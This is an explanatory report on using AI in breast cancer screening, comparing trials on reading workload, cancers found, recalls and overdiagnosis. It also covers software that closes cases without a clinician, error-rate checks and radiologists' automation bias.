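The rise in sensitivity is clearer statistically. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. However, some of the 76 might never have harmed anyone, and finding them would still raise sensitivity.

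### How many readings a programme saves

Under double reading, screening 100,000 women takes 200,000 readings. If 90,000 of them get one reader and 10,000 get two, the total falls to 110,000, which is 45% fewer.

In MASAI, screening with AI took 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07, a saving of 44.2%. A saving slightly above 45% might have been expected, since only 7.2% of the mammograms scored 10 and so needed two readings. Discussions seem to explain the difference, because their number hardly changed and both totals fit almost exactly if each discussion counts as two further readings.

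Reading time would probably fall by less than the number of readings, because the mammograms that lose their second reader are mostly easy ones, which radiologists read quickly. If a radiologist spends a minute on each mammogram in the top tenth of AI scores and 20 seconds on each of the rest, dropping the second reading for the rest would cut readings by 45% but reading time by 37.5%.

The number of readings also depends on the threshold for the top score. Transpara's makers designed it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but in Sweden fewer than that got the top score. If 20% of women had received it, the programme would have needed 120,000 readings per 100,000 women. A hospital that plans its staffing around the manufacturer's figure could easily be wrong by several thousand readings.

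The Capital Region of Denmark, around Copenhagen, uses AI in its routine screening programme, with one radiologist reading the mammograms that the AI scores low. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* that cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, while recalls fell by 20.5% and reading work by 33.5%. That saving in reading work is about what a programme would get by having one reader instead of two for two-thirds of women.

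The Danish figures compare women screened before the change with women screened after it. Anything else that changed in the meantime, such as staff or pandemic delays, could account for part of the difference. The figures still show that a programme can run this way outside a trial. They also suggest that the effect on recalls depends on local habits, since recalls fell markedly in Denmark but not in MASAI.

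### Using AI as the second reader

The main study of AI as a replacement for the second reader is ScreenTrustCAD, which AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes. At one hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI system read the same women's mammograms, so the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, a ratio of 1.04 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). One radiologist plus AI was therefore non-inferior, and it also led to about 4% fewer recalls.

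Comparing readers on the same women removes the risk that one group had more cancer by chance. But it means nobody in the study was screened by only one radiologist and AI. Radiologists may behave differently when they know a colleague will also read the image than when they know only software will. The design also can't show how each arrangement affects interval cancers, because every woman was screened by all three readers.

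GEMINI, a British study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen, took a more cautious approach to replacing the second reader and combined it with using AI as an added reader (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*). Two radiologists or other trained readers read every mammogram as usual. When the AI recommended recalling a woman they had cleared, experts looked at her mammogram again. These 1,345 extra reviews led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 more cancers. Most of these reviews took less than 30 seconds.

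The researchers then simulated a programme in which AI also served as the second reader, but only when it agreed with the first reader that a woman didn't need to be recalled. In every other case, a second person would still read the mammogram. On its own, this would have saved 37% of readings without missing any of the cancers that double reading found. Adding the extra reviews would have reduced the saving to 31%, but the programme would have found 10.4% more cancers with almost no change in recalls.

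The saving falls to 25% if two experts take part in each extra review, and to 19% if three do. It also applies only to women whose mammograms the software can read, which excluded about one in ten. These women would still need two human readers, so the saving over a whole programme would be nearer 28% than 31%.

GEMINI's weaknesses are that the whole saving is simulated, all the women came from one region, and the researchers don't yet have data on interval cancers. An IT fault also kept nearly 5,000 women's images from reaching the software. These women had similar rates of cancer and recall to the others, so the fault probably didn't distort the results, but a real programme has to plan for such faults.

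Simulations may also overstate how well a threshold will work in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's software on 115,973 stored mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32% and increased the number of cancers found by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran the software on new mammograms at twelve sites, the images differed enough from the stored ones that the threshold needed resetting.

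### Adding AI to two radiologists

Some programmes may prefer to keep both radiologists and use AI only to find more cancers, but there is little evidence for simply showing both of them the AI's marks. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 11,998 women that compared the results of radiologists using AI support with those for similar women from earlier years. For ordinary mammograms, cancers found rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. The increase of over 40% in cancers found is doubtful, given the size of the study and its use of past patients for comparison.

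The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women at six sites of one screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram with an AI score of 10 went to discussion, whatever the radiologists had decided.

The two radiologists found 105 cancers and the AI added ten, an increase of 9.5%. But the number of cases for discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose by 149, from 689 to 838.

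The German unit used the same algorithm as MASAI, according to the manufacturer. In Sweden, a score of 10 led to a second reading, after which the woman could be cleared, whereas in Germany it led to a panel review after two radiologists had found nothing. The German unit also recalled a larger share of women to begin with, so the arrangement may not explain the whole difference. Still, a programme should not assume that using the same software will produce the results seen in MASAI.

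Lehnen and colleagues also calculated that if AI had replaced one of the radiologists, the programme would have found about 110 cancers with 704 recalls. This looks better than double reading on both effort and cancers found, but the difference in cancers could easily be due to chance. AI and radiologists missed different cancers. Radiologists caught 13 cancers that the software scored below 10, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The study has no data on interval cancers, so it can't show how many cancers all three readers missed.

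The largest study of AI alerts also comes from Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, in which 119 radiologists at twelve sites screened 463,094 women. Software from the company Vara labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It raised an alert if a radiologist cleared one of the most suspicious 1.5%.

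In the AI group, radiologists saw an alert for 2,233 women and changed their assessment for 1,077. They recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably true of many, but two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and the other might have caught some of these cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI raised cancer detection from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 women, an increase of 17.6%, with no clear change in recalls. The main problem with this estimate is that radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the harder ones.

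The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to cases that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. The correction changed the results considerably. Before it, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group. The researchers checked their method in several ways, including a test with a pretend intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect. I think alerts probably help, but the estimated size of the benefit depends on a statistical model.

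### Newer trials in Spain and the UK

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further than any of these studies. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening* reports that the researchers applied two reading strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, the software labelled low-risk mammograms normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

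The Institut national du cancer's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* reports that radiologists' work fell by 63.6%, to about 0.73 readings per woman. Screening found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but recalls rose by 14.8%, and this time the researchers could not show that the AI strategy was non-inferior on recalls. The extra recalls came with ordinary mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several X-rays, recalls and cancers found stayed about the same.

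AITIC saved more than half of the readings only because it left most women's scans without a human reader, and that arrangement needs stronger evidence of safety than the others do.

The UK is running a much larger trial, EDITH, which has not yet reported results. The ISRCTN registry's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025) gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, and listed the trial as recruiting in November 2025. EDITH will test five AI products, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. MASAI tested only one, so EDITH should help show how far the results depend on the software.

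### Overdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis* means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery and other treatment she didn't need. Doctors can't tell which women these are. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of overdiagnosis that range from about 10% to over 50%.

A higher detection rate is a drawback if the extra cancers AI finds are mostly harmless, and the evidence on this is mixed. Of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and there were three in each group. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, compared with six in the control group, and finding those early probably helps. But the biggest rise among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

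The German results are more worrying. In PRAIM, in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the smaller rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could have been due to chance. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually has a better outlook.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers found in the MASAI trial suggest real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence against overdiagnosis, because a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm is also likely to be small and confined to the breast.

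A better test is to keep counting the cancers diagnosed in both groups. Because the researchers assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have developed cancer. By the end of the two-year follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain some of the gap of 65. The rest must be cancers that AI found early or cancers that would otherwise never have been noticed. If AI found them early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screening rounds, and the gap should close. A gap that never closes would mean that many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

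This comparison will get harder as Swedish regions adopt AI for everyone, since women from both groups will then have AI-supported screening. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of MASAI's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. For now, a programme can reasonably count the saved readings as a benefit, but it should be wary of counting every extra cancer detected as a benefit.

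### Countries with single reading

In the United States and South Korea, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram. These countries can't reduce readings as MASAI did, because they have no second reading to remove. Screening 100,000 women there takes 100,000 readings. It would take 110,000 if they adopted the Swedish rule and gave a second reader to the tenth of mammograms with the highest AI risk scores.

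Radiologists who read mammograms alone might find more cancers with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review and meta-analysis, includes a Korean study called AI-STREAM, in which single readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, an increase of 13.8%. Recalls did not change significantly. The study was prospective but not randomised. It suggests that AI marks can help a lone radiologist, but the software licence adds a cost that is not offset by fewer readings.

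American screening also differs in being annual, using tomosynthesis and serving a more diverse population, according to Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*. American radiologists recall about 10% to 12% of women, according to Wang and colleagues, compared with 2% in MASAI. AI might reduce false alarms more in the United States, where they are more common, but the Swedish trial can't show this.

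Even countries with double reading should be careful about interval cancers. Most Swedish women in MASAI were screened again after eighteen months to two years, but British women wait three years, so a cancer that British readers miss has longer to grow before the next mammogram.

### Choosing between the arrangements

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into one estimate of 13% more cancers found with AI, with a range from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using that estimate because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

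In August 2025, before MASAI's interval-cancer results came out, the European Society of Breast Imaging said that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, but that nobody knew the best way to do it (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, *ESR Essentials*, 2025). The MASAI results make the choice easier for a double-reading programme that is short of radiologists, because using the AI score to choose between one reader and two, with AI marks for support, is the only arrangement tested in a randomised comparison of interval cancers. A programme with enough radiologists might prefer alerts, which keep two readers and seem to add few recalls.

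The table leaves out the time that radiologists spend in discussions, except in the figures for MASAI and GEMINI.

| Arrangement | Human readings per woman | Change in cancers found | Change in recalls | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks shown to both readers (Spain) | 2 | +42% | +6% | Weak: compared with past patients |
| AI replaces the second reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | 1 | +4% | −4% | Moderate: same women, one hospital, no comparison of interval cancers |
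| Score decides between one reader and two (MASAI) | 1.15 | +29% | +8%, possibly chance | Strong: randomised, with interval cancers |
| Score decides between one reader and two (Denmark) | About 1.3 | +17% | −20.5% | Moderate: routine use, before and after |
| AI as second reader when it agrees with a clear result, plus extra reviews (GEMINI) | About 1.4 | +10% | −1% | Weak to moderate: extra cancers real, saving simulated |
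| AI as an added reader (Lehnen and colleagues) | 2, plus more discussions | +9.5% | +22% | Moderate: same women, one screening unit |
| AI alerts after a clear reading (PRAIM) | 2 | +18% | −2.5%, possibly chance | Moderate: very large, but radiologists chose when to use AI |
| AI clears low-risk women, two readers for the rest (AITIC) | About 0.7 | +15% | +15% | Moderate: same women, one screening unit |
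| AI support for a single reader (AI-STREAM) | 1 | +14% | No clear change | Moderate: prospective, not randomised |

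## Deciding which cases AI may close without a clinician

In most of the breast screening arrangements above, a radiologist still looks at every mammogram. The exception is AITIC, the Spanish trial, whose AI strategy cleared nearly two-thirds of women on the software's score alone. Software already issues results without a clinician in a few other areas, including diabetic eye disease and normal chest X-rays. A hospital considering such a system needs to know how many cases it would close and how many of those results would be wrong. The number of wrong results is much harder to find out, because nobody checks the closed cases unless the hospital arranges it.

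### Choosing the threshold

In the simplest design, the software clears every case that scores below a threshold and a radiologist reads the rest. With a higher threshold, the software clears more cases and saves radiologists more work, but it also misses more disease.

Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested software that sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. They used a state cancer registry to identify which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports their results as percentages, which are converted below to counts for 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer.

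| Who clears the women | Women cleared | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| AI clears low risk only | 5,820 | 4 |
| AI clears low and intermediate risk | 8,600 | 15 |
| Radiologists read every mammogram | 9,280 | 7 |

At the lower threshold, AI misses one cancer for about every 1,600 women it clears. At the higher threshold, it misses one in 560. The extra 2,780 women cleared at the higher threshold include 11 or 12 of the missed cancers, or about one in 240. A programme considering a higher threshold should look at the error rate among the additional women it would clear, because the average over everyone cleared understates it.

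Radiologists would also have missed some of the four cancers among the low-risk women. If AI cleared these women and radiologists read the rest as they do now, the programme would miss between 7 and 11 cancers instead of 7. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the cancers the software missed tended to be small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so some might have done little harm before the next screening.

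In AITIC, two radiologists also read every mammogram, which made it possible to count the cancers the software missed. The software cleared examinations that scored 1 to 7 out of 10. OncoDaily reports that it cleared 19,917 of 31,301 examinations, and that these included 11 of the cancers found by ordinary double reading. That is about one missed cancer for every 1,800 examinations cleared.

Whether missing 11 cancers is acceptable depends on the alternative. MASAI, the Swedish trial, used software from the same maker but had one radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms. Compared with that, closing the Spanish cases without a radiologist would save one reading per woman, or about 1,800 readings for each missed cancer. At the Swedish pace of 29 mammograms an hour, that is 62 hours of a radiologist's time per missed cancer. The true figure is higher, because a single radiologist would not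 have found all 11. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that in Norway, 23% of the cancers found at screening had been marked by only one of the two readers. A programme with a long queue of symptomatic patients might well use those hours better elsewhere.

The Spanish approach found 30 more cancers overall than double reading did, but the extra cancers came from the high-scoring mammograms, which two radiologists read with AI support. A programme could have that benefit and still give every low-scoring mammogram one reader. The overall gain therefore supports closing low-scoring cases without a reader only if the programme couldn't otherwise spare radiologists for the high-scoring ones.

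The miss rate, one in 1,800 on average, also differed by type of scan. Nine of the 11 missed cancers were on tomosynthesis scans. Based on the Institut national du cancer's workload figures for each type, the software cleared about 9,100 tomosynthesis scans and 10,800 ordinary mammograms. It therefore missed about one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans and one per 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. Eleven cancers are too few to show conclusively that the rates differ, but the gap justifies testing the threshold separately on each type of image.

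*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis scans. Sending only the high-risk scans to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70%, slightly more than in Spain, while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Neither this percentage nor the count of 11 in Spain includes interval cancers.

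### Letting AI decide only when it is certain

AI software can confidently give a low cancer score to a mammogram that shows cancer. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom, a doctoral candidate at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, and her colleagues tried to address this by having their model estimate both the probability of cancer and its uncertainty about each mammogram. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. If it is low, the software alone decides whether to clear the woman or recall her.

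The measure of uncertainty that worked best was the entropy of the average cancer score for the most suspicious region of the image. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is

> H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where *p* is the probability of "yes". It is 1 when *p* is 0.5, and it falls to 0.29 when *p* is either 0.05 or 0.95. The software therefore keeps the mammograms at both ends of the scale and passes the middle to radiologists, which is much like having two thresholds instead of one.

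The study used 41,469 examinations from a screening unit in Utrecht, half to set the cut-offs and half to test them. The software classed its predictions for 38% of the examinations as certain, so radiologists would have read only the other 62%. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 with this arrangement and 23.9 with double reading, and the detection rate was 6.6 instead of 6.7. Of the cancers that screening had originally found, the software would have cleared one, an in situ cancer in a 52-year-old woman that one of her two radiologists had also cleared.

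At the same specificity, the model found 61.6% of cancers and two radiologists found 72.3%, according to AJMC, an American journal of managed care. The arrangement still lost almost no accuracy, because the mammograms the model was worst at were referred to radiologists. On the rest, the model found 85.4% of cancers and two radiologists found 88.9%. The radiologists also did better on these mammograms than they did overall, which suggests that these were easier for everybody and that the ones left for humans would be harder than average.

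The saving of about 40% reported in headlines about this study is an estimate based on images taken between 2003 and 2018. Radiologists read those images without software handling the easy ones, and they might read differently if it did. Nobody measured reading time, which would probably fall by less than 38%. The software was also more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so a programme that screens many of them would save less. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably wouldn't apply directly to countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, and she wants a prospective trial.

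Letting the software recall women without a radiologist seems unnecessary. The software alone would have made 19% of the recalls, or about 4.5 women in every 1,000. If two radiologists checked each of those, they would catch some false alarms, and the reduction in work would fall only from 38.1% to about 37.6%. Verboom herself suggests letting software clear women but never recall them. The cost of false alarms also matters. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* found that reading by AI alone detected more cancers than other arrangements but cost more, partly because of what happened after the reading.

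### Checking a claimed error rate

People who want AI to close cases usually quote its negative predictive value. This figure is nearly always high in screening. Even clearing all 10,000 women in the earlier example without looking at their scans would give 99.4%. In the UCLA study, the negative predictive value was 99.9% for radiologists and 99.8% for AI when it cleared both low- and intermediate-risk women. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point meant 15 missed cancers with AI, compared with 7 for radiologists.

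Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* covers a March 2026 forum at which Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, proposed letting AI do the first read of mammograms, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center network, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his network's AI is "wrong only about 3 times out of 10,000".

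Published sources don't trace the claim any further than Lubarsky's remark. In the coverage, he gave no study, product or follow-up period. It's also unclear whether he meant results from the software alone or results that a radiologist had confirmed. If a radiologist had confirmed them, the error rate would be for the software and the radiologist together.

Readers can still check whether the figure is plausible. Suppose the software clears 9,000 of the 10,000 women. Three errors per 10,000 cleared women would then mean 2.7 missed cancers out of 60, a sensitivity of a little over 95%. If excluding high-risk women cut the number of cancers to 40, the sensitivity would be 93%. The UCLA radiologists reached 88.6%, and the AI there reached 94.0% only by flagging 41.8% of women.

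A sensitivity of 95% might be accurate, but it depends on which cancers are counted. If a hospital compares its software with what radiologists saw on the same day, a cancer that both missed isn't counted. In a Spanish comparison of this kind, the software was wrong in 5.5 of every 10,000 cases it cleared, which is close to Lubarsky's figure. Following women for longer gives much higher numbers. With standard double reading in Sweden, about 18 in 10,000 women had interval cancers over two years. In an American analysis of 3,468 examinations, described in AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*, doctors diagnosed five cancers within a year among women with negative results. That is about 15 per 10,000 negative results, though an estimate based on five cases is rough.

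If Lubarsky's hospitals had followed their patients for two years, his figure would make the software six times as safe as two Swedish radiologists. That is hard to believe, because some interval cancers are invisible at screening. The hospitals more likely followed patients for a short time or not at all. Even three errors in 10,000 negative results would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.6 to 9 per 10,000.

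Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that AI-only reads would immediately lead to patient harm and death, but he gave no figures. Some women would be harmed, as some already are when radiologists miss cancers. Based on the UCLA numbers, up to four more cancers per 10,000 women could be missed if AI cleared only the low-risk group. Closing cases without a radiologist may also spare healthy women unnecessary recalls. In a simulation described by WashU Medicine, radiologists no longer read very low-risk mammograms, so they raised no false alarms about them. This reduced recalls without reducing the number of cancers found. The university developed the algorithm with a start-up, and the result needs testing on real patients.

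### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for this damage. It was the first medical AI in the United States that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to return in a year, and the system gives no result if the photographs are too poor. It is still authorised, now as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since authorised competitors.

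The trial behind the 2018 decision, by Abràmoff and colleagues, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The FDA's review covers 819 of them with complete results. The software correctly referred 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 had more than mild disease, or about 430 per 10,000.

Missing one case in eight would be unacceptable in breast screening. The FDA could accept it for diabetic eye disease because the disease usually progresses slowly, the patient should come back in a year, and many people with diabetes don't have their eyes examined at all. A test that misses one case in eight can still find more disease than a better test that most patients skip. In a 2024 randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI examination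 during a clinic visit had it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist went within six months.

The same reasoning gives less support to AI in a breast screening programme that most women already attend, because the software there replaces a reading that a radiologist would otherwise have done.

### Normal chest X-rays

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, sells software called ChestLink that writes the final report for a chest X-ray if it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist. ChestLink received a CE mark in 2022, which allows European hospitals to use it without a radiologist reading the cases it closes. In the United States, a licensed physician still had to approve AI findings in radiology as of December 2025, according to Medical Brief, although some companies were experimenting with autonomous tools.

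Two studies show how many X-rays such software might close. Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from four Danish hospitals and published the results in *Radiology* in 2023. Keski-Filppula and colleagues tested commercial software on X-rays from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland, in 2022. Both studies used stored images, so no patient received an AI report.

| | Danish hospitals | Finnish primary care |
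|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,529 | 9,579 |
| Closed by AI | 130 (8.5%) | 1,701 (17.8%) |
| Abnormal X-rays among those closed | 10 | 9 |
| Sensitivity for abnormal X-rays | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 92.3% | 99.5% |

The Danish column shows the reverse of the breast screening problem. The software's sensitivity was 99.1%, but one in 13 of its "normal" reports was wrong because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. Most of the errors were minor, and the software missed only one of 617 X-rays with critical findings. The original radiology reports on the same X-rays missed far more abnormalities, with a sensitivity of about 72%.

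The Finnish result looks safer than the Danish one, probably in part because the Finnish study used a less strict test. Its nine misses were mild, such as a slightly enlarged heart, but the researchers took a second look only when the AI called an X-ray normal and the original report did not. They would have counted an abnormality that both had overlooked as a correct result. In Denmark, specialists in chest imaging labelled every X-ray again.

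A second Danish study, from 2024, shows why the seriousness of errors matters as well as their number. Plesner and colleagues set a different AI tool to miss the same share of abnormal X-rays as the radiology reports had, but the tool missed 27 critical findings while the reports missed 14. When the tool was set more cautiously, to find at least 95.4% of abnormal X-rays, it missed no more critical findings than the reports had. At 99%, it could still have closed nearly half of the normal X-rays.

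These shares also affect how much a hospital can pay for the licence. In the earlier worked example, AI closed 30% of a hospital's 100,000 X-rays, which left 60 cents per X-ray for the licence. That would fall to 27 cents if AI closed 17.8%, as in Finland, and to less than three cents if it closed 8.5%, as in Denmark. A hospital full of sick patients has few normal X-rays to close, so X-rays requested by family doctors are probably a better place to start.

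### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has extended the idea from reading images to treating patients. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI asks patients about their health and renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers liable to misuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. It runs under a temporary agreement that relaxes state rules and is not an FDA authorisation. Laws elsewhere may forbid software to do a licensed professional's work.

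In the first stage, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may renew drugs in that class on its own. This is a sensible way to begin, but 250 is a small sample. If physicians find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. (This limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked.) Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 renewals without a mistake.

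Doctronic told the state that its AI had agreed with physicians on treatment in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but renewing prescriptions is a different task. Urgent care patients have a new problem to describe, while the danger in a renewal often comes from something the patient doesn't mention, such as failing kidneys or a second drug from another doctor. No registry records renewals that a doctor would have refused, the way cancer registries eventually record missed cancers, so the pilot can measure harm only if somebody follows the patients.

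### Conditions for closing cases

The strongest proposals for autonomous AI give the software a narrow task. IDx-DR is limited to one question about one disease, and ChestLink may only report that an X-ray is normal. A hospital should specify the one result that the software may issue on its own and send every other case to a clinician. Under this rule, breast screening software could clear a woman but not recall her.

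The hospital also has to exclude patients for whom the evidence is missing or poor. In GEMINI, this meant about one mammogram in ten. Previous breast surgery and high inherited risk are other likely grounds for exclusion. Tomosynthesis might be another, if later studies confirm the Spanish pattern. Each exclusion reduces the saving, so a business case that assumes AI can close every case below the threshold will overestimate the saving.

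A patient whose result came from software alone needs a way to have a human review it. If a woman finds a lump two months after AI cleared her mammogram, her doctor should know that no radiologist has read the mammogram, and a radiologist should read it at once. Some women will want a human reading from the start. Verboom notes that most women prefer at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram, although those in the studies she cites were positive about AI in general. In GEMINI, where radiologists and other trained staff still read every image, only 0.5% of women opted out. More would probably do so if software were the only reader.

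Re-reading a sample of closed cases is a more useful safeguard when misses are common. In the Danish hospitals, re-reading 300 closed X-rays would find about 23 abnormal ones. In the Spanish screening programme, re-reading 300 closed mammograms would most likely find no cancers, and the programme would have to re-read about 5,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Screening programmes therefore do better to focus re-reading on cases that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and to match all closed cases against a cancer registry.

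Finally, before the software goes live, the hospital needs to agree on a rule for when to stop. The rule can't rely only on missed cancers, because they take too long to appear. A change in the share of cases the software closes shows up sooner, and statistical monitoring can detect it. If the software normally closes 64% of mammograms but closes 70% of 1,000 in one week, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. De Vries and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in GEMINI. Their AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, and one possible reason was a software update to the mammography machines. The manufacturer had advised recalibrating the AI before the study began, but there was no time.

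A stopping rule is of little use if nobody is available to read the cases. In AITIC, switching off the AI would have raised the number of readings from 22,768 to 62,602. If a programme had cut its staff to match the lower figure, those who remained would have to do nearly three times as many readings from the next day. Such a programme should arrange cover in advance, perhaps through an outside reading company, and include the cost in its estimate of what AI saves.

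## Making sure the radiologist's check catches AI errors

A radiologist's signature shows who is responsible for a report, but not how carefully she looked at the image. Suppose AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. A radiologist who judges every image independently finds 80 of those 100, leaving 20 undetected. One who feels reassured by the AI's "normal" result finds only 40, leaving 60 undetected. Both sign every report, so in either case the hospital can truthfully say that a human checked the AI's work.

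A radiologist can also lose cancers by rejecting AI results that were right:

> Missed cancers = (cancers the AI missed × share of these she also misses) + (cancers the AI found × share of these she dismisses)

The example assumes that she never dismisses a cancer the AI found. If she dismissed 5% of those 900, she would miss another 45, more than twice as many as the independent radiologist missed in total. A hospital therefore has to watch for radiologists trusting the AI too little as well as too much. Making them more suspicious of it may help them catch more of the cancers it missed but also lead them to dismiss more of the cancers it found.

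### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists thought an AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

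| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, misclassified over half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion.

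These figures probably exaggerate the harm. They compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so part of the gap reflects how much the correct suggestions helped radiologists. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer. Sánchez cautions against applying the results directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Real software is also likely to be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, though radiologists have less reason to double-check a tool that is nearly always right.

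A randomised experiment described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* did compare clinicians with their own unaided performance. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points. This drop was much smaller than the one in the mammography study, but still serious for a tool that hospitals buy to reduce errors.

Experience protects radiologists against some AI errors more than others. When the AI's suggested category in the mammography study was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it much further than experienced ones did. But the same review reports that all three groups were equally susceptible when the suggestion was too low. The second kind of error matters more for cancer, because it can lead a radiologist to clear a woman who needs further tests.

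Smaller experiments also show that experience helps readers catch AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 readings both with and without AI.

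*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with radiologists in training. Misleading AI nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant breast cases, while accuracy stayed about the same among trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation. A hospital has good reason not to let a new trainee check AI results alone, but it shouldn't assume that a senior radiologist won't be misled.

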